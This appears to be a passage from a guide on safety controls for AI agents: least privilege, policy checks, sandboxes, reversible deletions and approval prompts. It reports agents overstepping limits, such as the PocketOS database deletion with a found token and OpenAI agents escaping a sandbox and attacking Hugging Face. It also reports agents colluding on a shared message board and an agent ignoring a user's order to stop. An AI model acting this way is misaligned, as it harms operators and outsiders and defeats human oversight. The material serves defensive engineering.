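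A fixed script will never search for other credentials, but it will delete the machine that runs the quarterly accounts if someone typed the wrong date, even if the machine's name shows what it is for. An agent that only advises leaves the decision to people, and reviewing its suggestions takes time. At one minute per machine, checking 10,000 suggestions would take about 167 hours a year, or four working weeks. The company might accept that to save ten machines, but only if the reviewers stay attentive enough to catch those ten.

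NIOSH advises employers to compare a substitute's new risks with the original ones. OpenAI used Artifactory, a package service, so that sandboxes wouldn't have to contact public package registries directly, but this substitute also gave agents a shared place to leave messages. Wijk and colleagues found that agents could post on the July message board with only the permissions they needed to install packages, so OpenAI couldn't have closed the board just by reducing permissions. Loading the packages into each sandbox beforehand would have removed the shared service, but an agent that needed a package nobody had foreseen would have failed its task.

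Protective equipment, the bottom level of the hierarchy, transfers badly to AI agents because workplace employers must provide it when other controls don't make a job safe enough. NIOSH adds that a proper programme trains workers to use it. The volunteer who refused malicious code from an agent in London had received no warning from the institute running the test. An operator who counts on outsiders to protect themselves should at least tell them what might arrive and whom to call.

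### Where training and human oversight belong

Controls on an agent can be outside or inside the model. The NIOSH ranking has no close counterpart to this distinction. Credentials and network boundaries are outside the model, so engineers can read their configuration, test them, and expect them to work the same way after the developer updates the model. Training acts inside the model by changing its weights, and nobody can yet tell from those weights what an agent will do in an unfamiliar situation.

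Training an agent is therefore hard to rank. Like a relief valve, it is in place before anything goes wrong, and nobody has to remember to apply it. But it works only through the agent's choices, as does training a worker, which NIOSH counts as an administrative control. It seems closer to worker training than to a relief valve, because it can't stop an agent that has decided to act.

Human control is hard to rank too, because its strength depends on the system around the person. A University of York article on human control of autonomous systems discusses how such a system can reach a minimum-risk state, in which it can stop with as little danger as possible. A self-driving car may need a few tens of seconds to slow down and pull over, while a ship may have to keep operating for several days to reach port. The article adds that people need justified confidence in the human controls as well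 as in the machine.

How much an engineer can do with the same authority depends on the cleanup agent's design. The engineer has 100 days to object if the agent switches a machine off and waits that long before deleting it, but can do almost nothing if the agent deletes machines ten seconds apart.

### A weak control with a large effect

A system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any request, is near the bottom of the ranking, but OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that it can still have a large effect. In these experiments, run after the attack on Hugging Face, the Codex harness and system prompt could cut the tendency to attack outside infrastructure to less than 1% of its level under lighter research prompts.

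OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the prompt. The harness is ordinary software and may have made some actions harder regardless of the prompt. Testing the new prompt in the old harness, and the old prompt in the new harness, would separate the two effects. OpenAI also published the ratio without the underlying rates, and its descriptions of the result differ. One passage in the technical report names Codex, while another passage and the public summary name ChatGPT and put the reduction at more than a hundredfold. The phrase "can drop" probably describes a favourable result rather than a typical one.

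Still, a low rank is no reason to dismiss instructions. Qu and colleagues changed only the prompt, and a declaration of scope was enough to eliminate Claude Code's overreach in their scenarios. The ranking orders measures by what their effect depends on, not by the size of the effect, so a measure can work very well and still depend on the agent's conduct.

Instructions are also quick to add, whereas rebuilding a network takes weeks or months. NIOSH recommends administrative controls in a similar situation, while an employer is still putting better measures in place.

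### Why a lower average is not a barrier

The July experiments at OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Suppose that 10,000 agents run, and each has a 1% chance of attacking something outside its task. About 100 of them will do so. If better instructions cut the chance a hundredfold, to 0.01%, the expected number falls to one. The chance that at least one agent attacks is then

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

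An operator who wants to limit the total number of attacks has gained a lot, but one who can't tolerate even a single attack has gained much less, because at least one is still more likely than not.

The calculation assumes that agents act independently, but the agents on the message board didn't. A shared channel can turn one failure into hundreds. One agent started the main board, and more than 50 others joined within a few hours. Another agent found the 14 Hugging Face credentials and posted them for everyone.

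Other agents can also weaken an agent's restraint. One agent was going to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but recognised that its instructions concerned a different target and paused. Another agent, which had no authority to approve the action, then wrote "GO" on a shared board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent carried on, noting that "GO authorization arrived!" A company that measures how well a prompt works on average without such messages learns little about how well it will work when one arrives.

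A credential without the right to delete would block deletions by both the agent that paused and the one that didn't. It is a barrier because it works regardless of why the agent made the request. Barriers still have flaws. Agents escaped a sandbox that OpenAI had tested and validated by combining previously unknown weaknesses. The company concluded that operators should never assume any single control is fully robust.

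But a flaw in a barrier has a specific location, so once engineers find it, they can close it for every agent at once. A prompt that failed in one situation may need rewriting and new measurements, which may again miss the situation that matters. Instructions also help protect the barrier by reducing the number of agents that look for flaws in it. The two work well together, provided they don't fail for the same reason.

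### Whether to build, train or restrict

Some people think developers should not build the most autonomous agents. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that risks to people rise as users cede more control. It defines fully autonomous agents as systems that can write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints", and prefers semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) also opposes full autonomy. In the hierarchy of controls, not building fully autonomous agents is elimination, and building semi-autonomous ones instead is substitution.

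One objection to the proposal is that autonomy also makes agents useful. OpenAI still regards models that work persistently for long periods as crucial for complex problems, even though persistence contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. The definition is also hard to apply in practice. OpenAI had predefined constraints for its agents, but it didn't learn that the agents could get past them until they did. Developers who want to avoid building fully autonomous agents have to know whether their constraints will hold, so they need good engineering controls before they can apply the proposal.

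Others think the most promising approach is to train models to have good dispositions. Their best argument is that a model carries its disposition into every environment, including one where somebody forgot to set up a barrier. Dispositions may also become more important as models get better at finding flaws that human engineers have missed. The message board offers some support for this approach, since a few agents saw what the others were doing, called it unethical and left. OpenAI is now expanding this kind of training. It rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, and it is building exercises that teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions.

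The same message board shows why good dispositions aren't enough. Some agents took destructive actions to stop others from transferring private data. These actions may have been well meant, but they were hardly within the agents' authorised scope. Training can also fail without anyone noticing. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, pointed out that nobody had systematically checked whether models follow the behaviour guidelines that AI companies publish for them, and built an automated framework to do so. A good score would be reassuring about the situations tested, but because it is an average, it could still hide individual failures.

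*Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reported in November 2025 that Microsoft would put human control first, at the expense of maximum capability. Microsoft AI, the company's model-building division, has said it aims to build systems that tend towards a specific domain and work within limits, which amounts to substitution. In September 2026 the division released a 37-page draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public comment (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

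According to Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, the models must stay within the bounds their operators request, and may not expand their own goals or resist correction or shutdown by authorised people. Any agents they delegate work to must accept limits at least as strict and also honour shutdown instructions. A rule like that would have covered PHASEONE and its assignments, if the agents had followed it.

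Microsoft plans to use the finished version of its draft code to guide model development from 2027, so much of the code's effect will presumably come through training. Its disagreement with people who trust in good dispositions is therefore partly about which dispositions to train. In one simulation, GPT-5.5 wrote to investors about suspected fraud after its user had told it to stop. A developer who wants models to have a conscience might be torn about this, but under Microsoft's draft the model plainly went too far. Microsoft's approach seems safer for an operator who can't verify the agent's judgement, though it needs technical controls behind it as much as any other training does.

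All three positions mostly concern agents that overreach, misunderstand or pursue a reward. A separate field, AI control, deals with models that may be trying to subvert their safeguards.

The company with the cleanup agent doesn't train models, so it can leave most of this dispute to developers and start with its own task. Suppose nine in ten of the machines the agent deletes are test machines whose creators could have set an end date. A script can delete those, leaving the agent with 1,000 deletions a year instead of 10,000. If the agent still names the right machine 99.9% of the time, the company loses about one machine a year to wrong deletions instead of ten. The real figure may be higher, because the machines without an end date are probably the hard cases, and some engineers will enter the wrong date. Until the company changes the agent's credential, any of those 1,000 calls could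 still delete a production machine or a backup.

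## Limiting what an agent is able to do

The cleanup agent holds one permanent credential, and the cloud service carries out any request made with it. The company can instead put several steps between a request and the deletion, each designed to work regardless of why the agent made the request.

### One deletion, step by step

Suppose the agent is working on task 812, which is to clear out the search team's old test machines. It writes a tool call to delete a machine named search-test-04. The harness adds the agent's identity and the task number from its own records, since anything the agent writes could be wrong. It then passes the call to a policy program, which is ordinary software outside the model. This program looks the machine up in the cloud service's records and applies a rule:

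```
permit delete(machine) for a task only if
    task.stopped == false
    machine.environment == "test"
    machine.team == task.team
    machine.days_off >= 100
    machine.backup_time > machine.last_run_time
    minutes_since_last_deletion >= 30
otherwise refuse
```

Most of these conditions come from the company's hazard analysis.

If every condition holds, a credential service issues a credential that expires after five minutes and can be used only to delete search-test-04. The harness uses the credential, so the agent never sees it. The cloud service checks the credential and deletes the machine, and both the harness and the cloud service record the event in logs that the agent can't change. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends tamper-evident records at every stage of an agent's work, so that an investigator can also see what the agent read and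 planned.

Now suppose the agent confuses two names and asks to delete search-04, a production machine that customers depend on. The policy program finds that the machine is labelled "production" and has been off for zero days. It refuses, nobody issues a credential, and the log gains a line:

```
task 812 | delete search-04 | refused: environment is production; off for 0 days
```

Either condition would have been enough, which helps if somebody has labelled a production machine wrongly.

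The check has to happen after the model fills in the details of the call and before the tool runs. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), which deals with agents that disclose private information through tool calls, puts its check there and forwards only the details that pass. The agent must also be unable to change the values the check uses. If the cleanup agent could edit labels, it could relabel a production machine as a test machine and then delete it. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing such policies, lets the agent propose calls but not change the policy or issue approvals.

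### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, proposed eight design principles for shared computers. Under one of them, least privilege, every program and user should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident and leaves fewer programs to examine if someone misuses a privilege.

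Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. The policy program therefore reads the task's stop setting before every deletion rather than once a day.

The last line of the rule follows a third principle, fail-safe defaults, by refusing everything that the conditions don't permit. For example, if the cloud service returns no figure for how long a machine has been off, the comparison fails and the rule refuses the deletion. A fault in such a rule usually blocks legitimate work and somebody complains, whereas a fault in a list of forbidden actions allows something it should have blocked, possibly without anyone noticing.

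Few organisations come close to least privilege. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's finding that accounts in the cloud systems it analysed used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub had more access than they needed. The excess matters because agents sometimes use it. Across 544 test scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases. According to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), models do this more often after a tool has temporarily failed.

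In one respect, least privilege is easier to achieve for agents than for people. Companies usually grant permissions by role because nobody has time to reissue an employee's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text that software can read, and *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that software can therefore work out the permissions when it assigns the task. However capable an agent is, it can't misuse a credential that nobody has issued. *SkillScope* (2026) adds that the same action can be legitimate in one task and excessive in another. For example, the agent needs to delete search-test-04 for task 812 but has no reason to delete anything while writing its weekly summary.

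*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends other limits in addition to restricting which tools an agent can call. For the cleanup agent, this would mean checking whether the current step needs a deletion and which machine the call targets. The agent could see usage figures but not the contents of any disk. If it delegates part of the job to another agent, that agent should get only the permissions needed for that part.

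### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking management software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database despite written safety rules. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When a credential didn't match, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It looked for a credential that would let it delete the volume and found a token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane writes that nobody there knew it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider, and nine seconds later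 the production database was gone, along with the backups in the same volume.

The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payments, calendars and emails.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees with Crane about the request but not about the tokens. Crane says every Railway token gives full access, while Abdelwahab says the company also offers tokens limited to a workspace, a project or an environment. PocketOS had one with the broadest scope, and Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest way to create a token produced one with more access than the work required. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles applies here, which is that protection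 should be so easy to use that people routinely apply it correctly.

Narrower tokens might not have prevented the database's deletion. As Abdelwahab describes them, they mostly limit where a token works rather than what it can do there. A token for managing production domains would presumably need access to the production environment, where it might also be able to delete a volume. Crane asks for tokens limited by operation as well, which would have kept a domain token from deleting volumes.

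Railway's own safeguard failed because it lacked complete mediation, meaning it didn't cover every route to deletion. Railway waited 48 hours before erasing a volume that a person deleted through the website's dashboard, but it erased volumes deleted through the programming interface at once. Another customer had already lost a volume this way on 13 April. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told that customer that the delay applied only to the dashboard. On 1 May, a week after the PocketOS deletion, Railway (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for the programming interface.

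Tom's Hardware reported that PocketOS eventually got its data back. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disasters, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. So at least one copy had survived, but more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. A backup is much less useful if nobody knows it exists or how long it takes to restore.

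### How much a policy check stops

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested a policy check on agents that nobody was attacking. Their program turns a written company policy into rules and applies them to each tool call. They tried it on a simulated airline help desk, where the agent's prompt contained the policy, including a rule that customers can't change basic-economy bookings.

Without the check, 234 of the 353 calls that changed something (66.3%) broke the policy. With it, 3 of 116 (2.6%) did. The 66.3% figure depends partly on a strict reading of when the agent must ask the customer to confirm, and a looser reading gives 36.8%. The number of compliant calls barely changed, from 119 to 113, which suggests that the check did not stop much legitimate work. Yu and colleagues also found that the agent completed its tasks at least as often as before.

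How many unauthorised calls a check stops depends on what it examines. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tests four kinds of check against 33 unauthorised calls written for the study.

| What the check looks at | Unauthorised calls let through, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Only which tool the agent calls | 27 |
| The tool, and simple tests of the call's details | 18 |
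| The tool, and thorough tests of the details | 6 |
| Permissions tied to the task, and where confidential data may go | 1 |

These calls were designed to defeat weak checks, so the counts apply to a determined attacker rather than an agent making honest mistakes. Still, a company that lets an agent use "delete" without checking which machine it names has barely restricted the agent.

Aljumaily and colleagues also tested two small open models on data containing malicious instructions. With the strictest check in place, the models attempted the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of runs, and the check let 1.3% and 7.7% through. A larger model would probably make different attempts, but the program would apply the same rules to them.

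### Sandboxes, networks and speed

A policy program can check a deletion because the call names the action and the machine. A coding agent with a command line is harder to check this way, since one command can start a program that does hundreds of things. An operator can run such an agent in a sandbox, which limits what any command can affect.

A sandbox has to restrict access to both files and the network. If it restricts only files, the agent can send out whatever it is allowed to read. If it restricts only the network, the agent can read credentials stored elsewhere on the computer and change files that other programs rely on. In a sandbox containing only the files for its task, the PocketOS agent would not have found the domain token.

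A network rule might also have blocked the agent's request to Railway. But the staging environment was on Railway too, so the agent may have needed that connection for legitimate work. A network rule can control which systems an agent contacts, but usually not what it asks them to do, so the operator still needs to give the agent a credential with narrow permissions.

Many sandboxes are containers, which separate programs but share the core of the host computer's operating system. A flaw in that core can expose the host. A virtual machine has its own operating system, which makes it a stronger barrier, but it usually uses more computing resources.

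Rate limits reduce the damage from a run of wrong actions. With a script doing most of the work, the company's agent needs to make only about three deletions a day. The 30-minute gap between deletions would still allow 16 in an eight-hour night when nobody is watching. A daily cap could lower that to five, though the agent might fall behind after a busy month. A rate limit can't prevent damage from the first action, however, and PocketOS lost its database to a single request.

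### How a shared service connects separate agents

Operators should also separate agents from one another, so that one agent's mistake or bad idea doesn't spread to the others. Each agent should have its own credential and storage, and there should be no shared place where agents can write. OpenAI's research agents had separate sandboxes, but they shared a credential for Artifactory, the package service where they built a message board.

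A service that sandboxes share can defeat their isolation. Suppose two sandboxes can't contact each other or the internet, but both can contact a package service that can reach the internet. Even if every network rule works, an agent in one sandbox can leave data in the service for an agent in the other to find. It may also be able to get the service to fetch a web page for it. Security engineers call such a service a confused deputy, because it uses its own permissions on behalf of a requester that lacks them.

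METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the July message board. OpenAI needed to permit only one connection to Artifactory for each agent, but this created a possible path between every pair of agents, or about 720,000 paths that nobody had to approve. An engineer who lists the permitted connections will miss these paths unless the list also shows what each shared service can reach and what its users can leave on it.

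Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to share as little as possible between users, a principle they called least common mechanism. They warned that every shared mechanism is a potential information path. Anything that one user can change and another can see may carry a message.

Besides Artifactory, OpenAI ran WebCache, which let some research workloads fetch pages from the internet under central controls. On 26 May, agents used it to send data out as well as fetch pages, and set up a relay on a public hosting service through which they could reach other sites. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, but it shows that a service meant to be read-only needs technical restrictions to enforce that.

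OpenAI is rebuilding this environment and restricting its outbound connections to a tightly controlled set of approved destinations. High-risk workloads may not reach the internet, directly or through another system, except for a cached service that specific work requires. Their code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. Separate controls at the sandbox and in the cluster of computers that runs the sandboxes restrict their network access. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that these workloads can still reach. It is also adding controls to stop a workload from changing its own network boundary, and developing tools that use its own models to test all these protections regularly.

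The network layer in the cluster matters because on 9 July agents took control of the virtual machine around a sandbox. An agent that can do this may also be able to switch off network rules inside that machine, but not rules that other computers enforce. However, OpenAI's outbound controls held in July, and agents went around them through Artifactory. The work on shared services seems more important than the additional network layer because it addresses the route the agents took.

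The two layers also need to be independent in practice. If one administrator's account can change both, an agent that obtains it can open both. This risk is realistic because agents had administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure on 19 July. OpenAI could reduce it by giving different teams control of the two layers and keeping their credentials in separate systems.

### Making actions reversible

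Some wrong requests will pass every check, so an operator also needs ways to catch or undo them. The company can start with a trial run, which lists what a job would change without changing it. At 1,000 deletions a year, a weekly list should contain about 19 machines. If it contains 300, someone can investigate before any of them is deleted.

A trial run predicts fairly well what ordinary software will do, but an agent may choose differently the second time. The company should therefore save the trial run's list of machines and let the real run delete only those. Railway's dashboard similarly collects proposed changes for the user to review and applies them only when the user confirms.

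A delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake that the list didn't reveal. The length of the delay should depend on how long a mistake can go unnoticed. If an agent deletes a volume at six on a Friday evening, Railway's 48-hour delay ends at six on Sunday, before an office that closes for the weekend reopens. PocketOS would have had enough time, because Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The machine that runs the quarterly accounts needs the company's full 100 days.

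The delay adds storage costs. With 1,000 deletions a year and a 100-day wait, the company stores the disks of about 274 switched-off machines at any time. At an assumed $5 a month each, that costs about $1,370 a month. The company still saves the larger cost of running the machines. It must also ensure that the agent's credential can't shorten the delay or empty the store of deleted disks, or the agent could remove the safeguard along with the machine.

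Backups protect against mistakes that people notice after the delay ends, provided that the backups aren't lost along with the original. In its guide to backing up databases, Railway advises customers to combine three kinds: scheduled copies of the volume, a record that can restore the database to a chosen moment, and exported copies that the customer controls "end to end". An exported copy in an account with another provider would have survived the PocketOS deletion.

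The company can keep its backups in a separate account that collects them from the main one, so that no credential in the main account can change or delete them, even if the agent finds one it was never meant to have. Restoring a few machines every month would show whether the backups work and how long a restore takes.

Some of an agent's actions can't be undone. A company can hold an outgoing email for ten minutes, but after that someone may have read it. A backup can't make leaked data secret again. For such actions, operators have to rely mainly on restrictions set beforehand.

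### Interlocks and containment

Chemical plants use similar controls called interlocks, which block an action until some condition holds. In the reactor that Thomas uses for teaching, an interlock could keep the catalyst valve shut unless a sensor detects cooling water, even if the worker at the valve believes the water is on. Similarly, the agent's beliefs don't affect whether the policy program allows an action. Both the interlock and the policy program should block the action when the measurement is missing.

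Interlocks work best when they measure the danger itself. *ConfGuard* (2026) does this for agents that plan maintenance on industrial machines, rejecting values that don't fit a calibrated physical model of the machine. Other policy checks mostly consider where a value came from and which tool may receive it. The two kinds of check catch different calls, so a plant can run both. For the cleanup agent, which has no physical model to check against, the closest equivalents are facts that the cloud service records itself, such as how long a machine has been off. These are stronger evidence than a label that somebody typed.

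Workers in industrial plants sometimes bypass an interlock that keeps interrupting them, and engineers will do the same with a policy that often refuses legitimate calls. They may give the agent a broader credential temporarily and forget to withdraw it. A temporary exception should therefore have an owner and an end date, and the credential service can enforce the date.

Containment limits how far something can get if it escapes. Many industrial plants build a wall around a storage tank to hold the contents if the tank leaks, whatever the cause. Sandboxes and backups kept in a separate account serve the same purpose.

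The comparison is weaker for strength, because an engineer can calculate how high the wall must be from the volume of the tank, but nobody can make a similar calculation for most software barriers. Saltzer and Schroeder used passwords as an example of a barrier whose strength can be calculated. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible passwords of four letters, so a computer that tries a million a second will find any of them in under half a second. Most other protections fail because someone finds a flaw, and Saltzer and Schroeder considered it very difficult to estimate how long that search would take. Old estimates are even less useful when agents can look for flaws themselves. OpenAI's agents also shared what they found with each other, which has no equivalent in leaking tanks.

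### What restrictions cost and what they miss

A policy check takes little computing time. Yu and colleagues' check decides within microseconds without calling a language model. The larger drawback is that such checks sometimes refuse legitimate work. On 16 simulated banking tasks without any attack, their check reduced the success rate from 79.2% to 70.8%, although with so few tasks the difference could be due to chance.

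In one of the failures, the user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The policy permitted payments only to recipients whom the user had named or paid before, but the recipient's account number appeared only in the bill. The check refused the payment because it couldn't distinguish an honest bill from one in which an attacker had changed the account number. Yu and colleagues found that nearly all of the lost usefulness came from tasks like this, where the agent has to act on information it finds by reading.

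Almost all of the cleanup agent's work is of this kind, because its job is to find machines that nobody has named. If a person had to name every machine first, the company would have little use for the agent. The company therefore has to rely on other conditions, such as the 100 days and the backup.

Badly written rules can also stop an agent from working. Yu and colleagues had a language model translate the airline's policy into 79 candidate rules. Only 10 passed their automatic checks and a vote across repeated translations. One rule, that the agent must identify the customer "before any action", blocked the two lookup tools the agent needed to identify anyone. They caught faults like this by testing whether each rule could work with the available tools, and they replayed the rules against old conversations to see which successful work would have been blocked. The company can likewise test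 a new rule against its past deletions before turning it on.

Blunt restrictions are easier to write than precise ones, but they block more legitimate actions. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the example of a sandbox that prevents leaks by forbidding all external email. The paper proposes tracking which documents and messages influenced each action, so that the system can block an email containing private data and let others through. This tracking requires more software, which may have its own faults. Saltzer and Schroeder advised keeping protection mechanisms small enough for people to inspect.

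Even a precise policy can allow misuse, because it checks whether an action is permitted, not whether it is a good idea. In 8 of 288 attacked banking runs, the agent diverted a payment to someone the user had paid before, which the policy allowed. Aljumaily and colleagues found a similar problem with their strictest check. In simulations where an attacker fully controlled the model, it still did something unauthorised in 23.1% of runs. It could write a false report to a permitted file, or put a harmful link in an email to a permitted recipient. Harm averaged only 0.69 on their ten-point scale, because the check had blocked the more powerful tools. But they conclude that further checks on the details of a call won't stop the remaining unauthorised actions, because those details are all valid.

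*Agenra* points out that a monitor also can't enforce a rule nobody wrote down. For instance, the company's rule covers only deletion, so an agent that may switch off any machine that looks idle can still cut off a service to customers. The company therefore needs a second rule that limits shutdowns to test machines too.

Both rules would still permit some mistakes. Suppose a researcher switches off a test machine before six months of leave, intending to continue the experiment afterwards. After 100 days the machine meets every condition for deletion, and the agent may reasonably conclude that nobody needs it. The researcher can recover the experiment only if the company keeps its backups long enough, and Railway's longest standard schedule keeps them for three months.

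## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

Asking the researcher on leave would have saved the experiment. But if the company asks someone about every deletion, people will soon answer without reading, so it has to choose which actions are worth a person's attention.

### Sorting the agent's actions

The company can judge each action by its severity, reversibility and reach. Severity is how much harm the action does if the agent picks the wrong target. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a scale from 0 to 10 for harmful actions. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

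An action is reversible if the company could undo it in time. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of 156 test scenarios about when agents should ask, gives the example of a user who wants generated files cleaned out of a Downloads folder. The agent could follow that instruction by moving a thumbnail to the Trash, which gives the user 30 days to restore it, or by deleting it permanently.

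Reach is whether the action affects anyone outside the company, as an email or an interrupted service does.

The sorting then takes three steps:

1. If the agent never needs the action, withhold the permission, so that nobody has to approve it.
2. If the effects stay inside the company, and a mistake would be minor or the company could undo it in time, let the action run and log it.
3. Ask a person about everything else, including any action that is hard to place.

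| Action | If the agent is wrong | Can the company undo it? | Does it reach outsiders? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read usage figures | Nothing changes | Nothing to undo | No | Run |
| Switch off a test machine | An engineer's work stops | Yes, within minutes | No | Run and tell the creator |
| Delete a test machine after 100 days off | Someone loses work | Yes, while the backup lasts | No | Run from a weekly list |
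| Delete a test machine whose creator is away or unknown | Someone loses work | Perhaps not, if the backup expires before anyone notices | No | Ask the creator or a stand-in |
| Email a contractor about a machine | The contractor receives wrong or confidential information | No | Yes | Ask the platform team |
| Delete a production machine or a backup | Customers lose service, or the company loses its last copy | Not reliably | Yes | Withhold the permission; two people do it by hand |

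The policy program should apply this table, because agents ask for approval less often than they judge necessary. Pochampally had ten models judge proposed actions and then carry out the same tasks with tools. Every model asked less often when acting than when judging, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. But three of the models followed explicit written rules almost perfectly, so the company should also put the table in the agent's instructions.

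### The cost of asking every time

If all 10,000 yearly deletions need approval at 30 seconds each, the company spends about 83 hours a year on approvals. Thirty seconds is realistic for someone who reads the request. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers approved or denied an agent's proposed actions. The median decision took 16 seconds with an ordinary prompt and 33 seconds with one that explained the consequences. At those speeds, 10,000 approvals would take about 44 hours with the ordinary prompt and 92 hours with the explanatory one, but volunteers approved more than twice as many unsafe actions with the ordinary prompt.

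If a script handles routine deletions, the agent is left with 1,000 a year, which take about eight hours to approve. The company can also batch these deletions into a weekly list of about 19 machines, which cuts the interruptions from 1,000 to 52 a year. Batching saves no reading time if the reviewer still spends 30 seconds on each machine, and a reviewer might approve all 19 with one click after checking two or three.

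Requiring approval only for the riskier deletions saves more time. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 machines have a creator who is away, has left or is unknown. The company could review each of these for five minutes, ten times as long as before, and the total would be just over four hours a year. It would get about one request a week, few enough for each to stand out. Some wrong deletions would be among the other 950 machines, and for those the company would have to rely on the weekly list, the 100-day wait and the backups.

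Sending a reviewer fewer requests may be safer than sending all of them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is fully reliable for 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. When the reviewer saw all 125 actions in the test set, 57% of the dangerous ones went through. When the system sent only the 64% of actions it scored as riskiest, 42% of the dangerous ones went through. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, so the simulation doesn't show how many requests a real reviewer can handle.

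### Why people approve by habit

According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the figure as 93%. Most commands are harmless and should be approved, so a high rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding session and replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

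If the company's reviewers did as well as these testers, they would catch one or two of the ten wrong deletions among 10,000. That would take roughly 60 hours of attention for each machine saved. Real reviewers might do better, since the testers were not working on their own projects and had little at stake. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts with automatic review.

People can do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated day of an agent's work. Those who had to approve or refuse every action refused about 60% of the ones that went beyond the assigned task. The prompts described actions in plain language, and 7 of the 18 actions went beyond the task, so participants often had reason to refuse. When only one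 request in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer can go months without a reason to refuse anything.

Many developers know that they don't always review permission requests carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those surveyed, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of working faster.

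Users tired of approval prompts also turn them off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of those, the actions were approved automatically, often because users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

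Letting users write their own standing rules doesn't solve this. In another part of Yan's study, 35 people could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. They may have felt protected by their rules, even though most of those rules only postponed the decision.

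### What an approver needs to see

An approval prompt that shows only the next step can omit what makes that step dangerous. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent later copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so a reviewer who doesn't know what the file contains has no reason to refuse.

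One study compared four approval prompts, each giving reviewers more help than the one before. Reviewers approved 55.0% of unsafe actions when they saw a short description and 43.3% when they also saw the exact details of the call. Adding the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps lowered the rate to 32.5%. When the prompt also explained the combined consequence of those steps, the rate fell to 24.2%, although this last improvement could be due to chance. Half of the requests were unsafe, so reviewers had far more reason to be suspicious than they would at work.

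For the cleanup agent, a useful request might look like this:

```
Delete:         search-exp-11
Task 812:       "clear out the search team's old test machines"
Creator:        on leave until 1 March
Last run:       1 September (off for 104 days)
Restorable:     until 1 February
If no answer:   keep the machine
```

The request should highlight that the company will lose the backup a month before the creator returns. Salerno and colleagues likewise recommend making reversibility clearer in permission requests. As with deletion calls, the harness should fill in the details from the cloud service's and the company's records, not from the agent's description. The request should go to the creator or a colleague on the same project, since the platform team can't know whether the experiment matters.

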